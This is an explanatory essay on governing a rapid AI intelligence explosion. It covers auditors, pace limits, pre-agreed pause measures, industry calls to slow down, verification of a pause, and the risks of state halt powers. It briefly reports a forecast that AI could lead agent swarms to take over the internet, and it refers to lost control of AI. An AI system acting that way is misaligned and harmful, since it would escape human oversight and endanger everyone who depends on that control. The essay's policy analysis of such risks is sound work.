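A yearly safety check becomes weaker as research accelerates. Requiring a company to pass a review before it lets each model work on its successor avoids this problem, because faster research then leads to more frequent reviews. The reviews may slow the research down, which is partly their purpose.

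Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, propose several measures of this kind. They do not specify most of the exact triggers, so the last two in the table are only examples.

| Measure | What would set it off | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the automation of AI research | A company's AI reaches the frontier, or a set level, in research ability | The company, reporting to government and auditors |
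| Resident auditors | The same, or a plan to use a new model internally | Accredited private auditors or government evaluators |
| Limits on the pace of capability gains | Progress above an agreed multiple of its earlier rate | The company slows down, and a regulator decides when it may resume |
| Emergency measures prepared in advance | Agreed signs of an intelligence explosion or of lost control | Government, working with companies and data centres |

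The reports would cover what the state laws leave out, such as the share of research that AI does, how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how a company divides its spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. They would have to be frequent, because with quarterly reports a regulator might have seen only one figure between March and August 2026, when largely unsupervised AI work at Anthropic went from rare to common.

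Kwon and Casper suggest a trigger that is harder to dispute, based on the total compute a company has used to run a model internally. Companies would struggle to redefine this total, and a regulator could check it more easily than a claim about risk. It would have reflected the 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute that went to coding models. But it is a poor measure of danger, since a company could use just as much compute on harmless work.

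Resident auditors could notice a change within days. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants with access to live monitoring data, and Chan and colleagues also mention the federal agency that supervises national banks. METR's time inside Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn a lot this way, but METR could not publish its best evidence or stop any work. An auditor would need to be able to report directly to a regulator with those powers.

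Auditors would also need to be independent of the companies they examine. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Illinois forbids companies from making an auditor's payment depend on the result, but an auditor still has a reason to avoid losing such a valuable client.

Limits on the pace of progress are the most direct response to an explosion, but compliance with them is the hardest to measure. If a rule allowed a company at most one year of progress, at its pace before October 2025, in any six months, a company moving at twice that pace would be at the limit. At ten times that pace, it would use up its allowance in about five weeks and have to wait almost five months. METR's estimate for Anthropic, made after weeks of internal access, was too uncertain to establish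 whether the company was above or below that limit. A limit on compute would be easier to enforce, but a software-driven explosion could continue on the chips a company already had.

The emergency measures are meant to save time by settling difficult decisions in advance. Chan and colleagues suggest, for example, that data centre operators and governments develop ways to pause particular AI research jobs without shutting down everything else. Companies could also run risky tests on networks with no outside connection. The National Law Review recommends a system from finance, where brokers must name the people who supervise their automated trading. An AI company would name a senior person with the authority to pause a system, and would need documented human approval before a model modified itself or built its successor. That person could act within minutes, whereas a regulator might need days,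 but would also work for the company that would lose the most from stopping.

### Calls to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development so that safety research and public institutions could catch up. The company expected that it would pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but it did not offer to pause alone. It thought that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in the lead and might benefit a less cautious developer.

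Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster, if researchers used the time to make AI safer. Without a slowdown, he warned, AI might within six to 12 months be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) lists the main parts of his plan:

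- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic planned to do this on its own, with desks, badges and laptops for the evaluators.
- The US government could issue antitrust waivers, so that competing companies could agree on safety standards.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so that companies in China and elsewhere did not speed up while American ones slowed down.

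Amodei considered regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method because it would also bind those unwilling to cooperate. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours. Their support was politically significant but required little of them, since none had to slow down unless the others did. The White House accord, which their companies signed 17 days later, has four layers, none of which limits the pace of development.

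Critics saw Amodei's plan as a way to protect the largest companies. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that Amodei did not explain how he reasoned from the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards, to a takeover of the internet within a year. It also describes his plan as a way to raise rivals' costs, in which Anthropic voluntarily accepts a burden and then asks governments to impose it on everyone else. The American Conservative adds that start-ups could not afford heavy regulation and that established companies would benefit.

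The objection about the forecast is fair, although the case for slowing down doesn't depend on a swarm arriving within a year. The suspicion about motives is harder to evaluate, because a company that sincerely feared losing control of AI and a company that wanted to hold its competitors back would both want rules that bound those competitors. The rules can reduce the harm to newcomers. The state laws, for example, reserve most duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

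US antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle, because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they supply. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Whatever the courts decide, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even informal talks. A government-imposed limit on every company would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would not be agreeing among themselves.

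On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 too. Even if the negotiations succeed, governments might therefore agree on principles only after AI has taken over much of the research into AI, and they would still have to turn those principles into rules.

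### Verifying a pause

Countries have verified limits on dangerous technology before. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. But the methods and trust behind such agreements took decades to build, and the company thinks there will not be that much time with AI.

AI is also harder to inspect. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and the same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or run AI systems that do research. Inspectors who saw a busy data centre would not know whether its operator was breaking the agreement. They would need to know what the chips were doing, but companies and governments would be reluctant to share that information because it could reveal trade secrets or military work.

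A ban on large training runs would be easier to check than a ban on AI research, since a large run occupies many chips for weeks, while research can continue on a small share of a company's chips. Once AI can replace human researchers, a company with enough compute to run 20 million AI researchers (Chan and colleagues' central estimate for OpenAI) could secretly run 200,000 on 1% of its capacity. They would still need chips for experiments, but during a ban on large training runs they could develop better algorithms that the company could use once the ban ended.

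The reward for cheating also grows with the speed of research. If inspectors need three months to catch a cheat, a company working at today's pace gains three months on its competitors. At ten times that pace, it gains the equivalent of two and a half years of today's research. An agreement that was good enough in 2026 could therefore fail during an intelligence explosion, even if the inspectors were just as competent.

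Countries would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides, which would be difficult even if no country cheated. If the pause ended when safety research had caught up, for example, the company most confident in its own methods would want to resume first, and its rivals would have reason to doubt its judgement. Chan and colleagues want governments to fund verification research now, so that the tools exist if countries later reach an agreement.

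### An explosion inside one company

Some people doubt that governments need special powers to deal with fast AI progress. Their arguments may not apply to an intelligence explosion inside a single company, which laws are least able to control.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption of AI to be slow, so governments can watch its effects and adjust. That could leave plenty of time for laws on AI's use in the economy, such as those on jobs or medical devices. But an intelligence explosion inside one company would change the balance of power before anyone else adopted the technology. A small group with secret access to a far better AI could use it to influence officials or break into computer systems. Slow adoption would widen the gap between this group and everyone else, who would still be using older tools.

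Governments could also work faster by using AI to draft rules, analyse companies' reports and monitor research as it happens. But most of the delay in lawmaking has other causes. New York's governor and legislature spent months negotiating the RAISE Act, and companies then had nine months to prepare for the final version. If drafting and analysis took up a third of an 18-month process and AI made them instant, the process would still take a year.

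A government would usually have weaker AI than the company it was supervising. If officials use the best public model and the company's internal model is three months newer, they are three months of progress behind. If progress were ten times faster, the same delay would put them two and a half years behind, measured at today's pace. Early access would narrow this gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a law could guarantee it access to the same models the companies use internally.

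The most serious objection is that governments could abuse a power to stop research. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law might let a government slow every company except a favourite. That company could then race ahead with nobody able to check it, which is what the law was meant to prevent. A halt could also help a foreign competitor. If a company leads by three months and has to stop for six, a rival that continues at the same pace ends up three months ahead.

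Halting becomes less damaging to a company as an explosion develops. After six months at ten times today's pace, the same company would lead by almost five years, provided nobody had stolen its work, and a six-month halt would hardly affect its position. By then, though, it would have a model far beyond anything outsiders had tested. A government is therefore likely to face the strongest opposition at the start, when a halt would be most useful but the company's lead is small and the evidence of an explosion is still weak.

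Lawmakers could make abuse of the power to order a halt less likely by setting the conditions for its use in advance. They could publish a single trigger that applies to every company, have each halt expire after a few weeks unless a court extends it, and require the government to show the court the measurements behind its decision. These safeguards would work only if the measurements existed, and today most of them are held by the companies that would have to stop.
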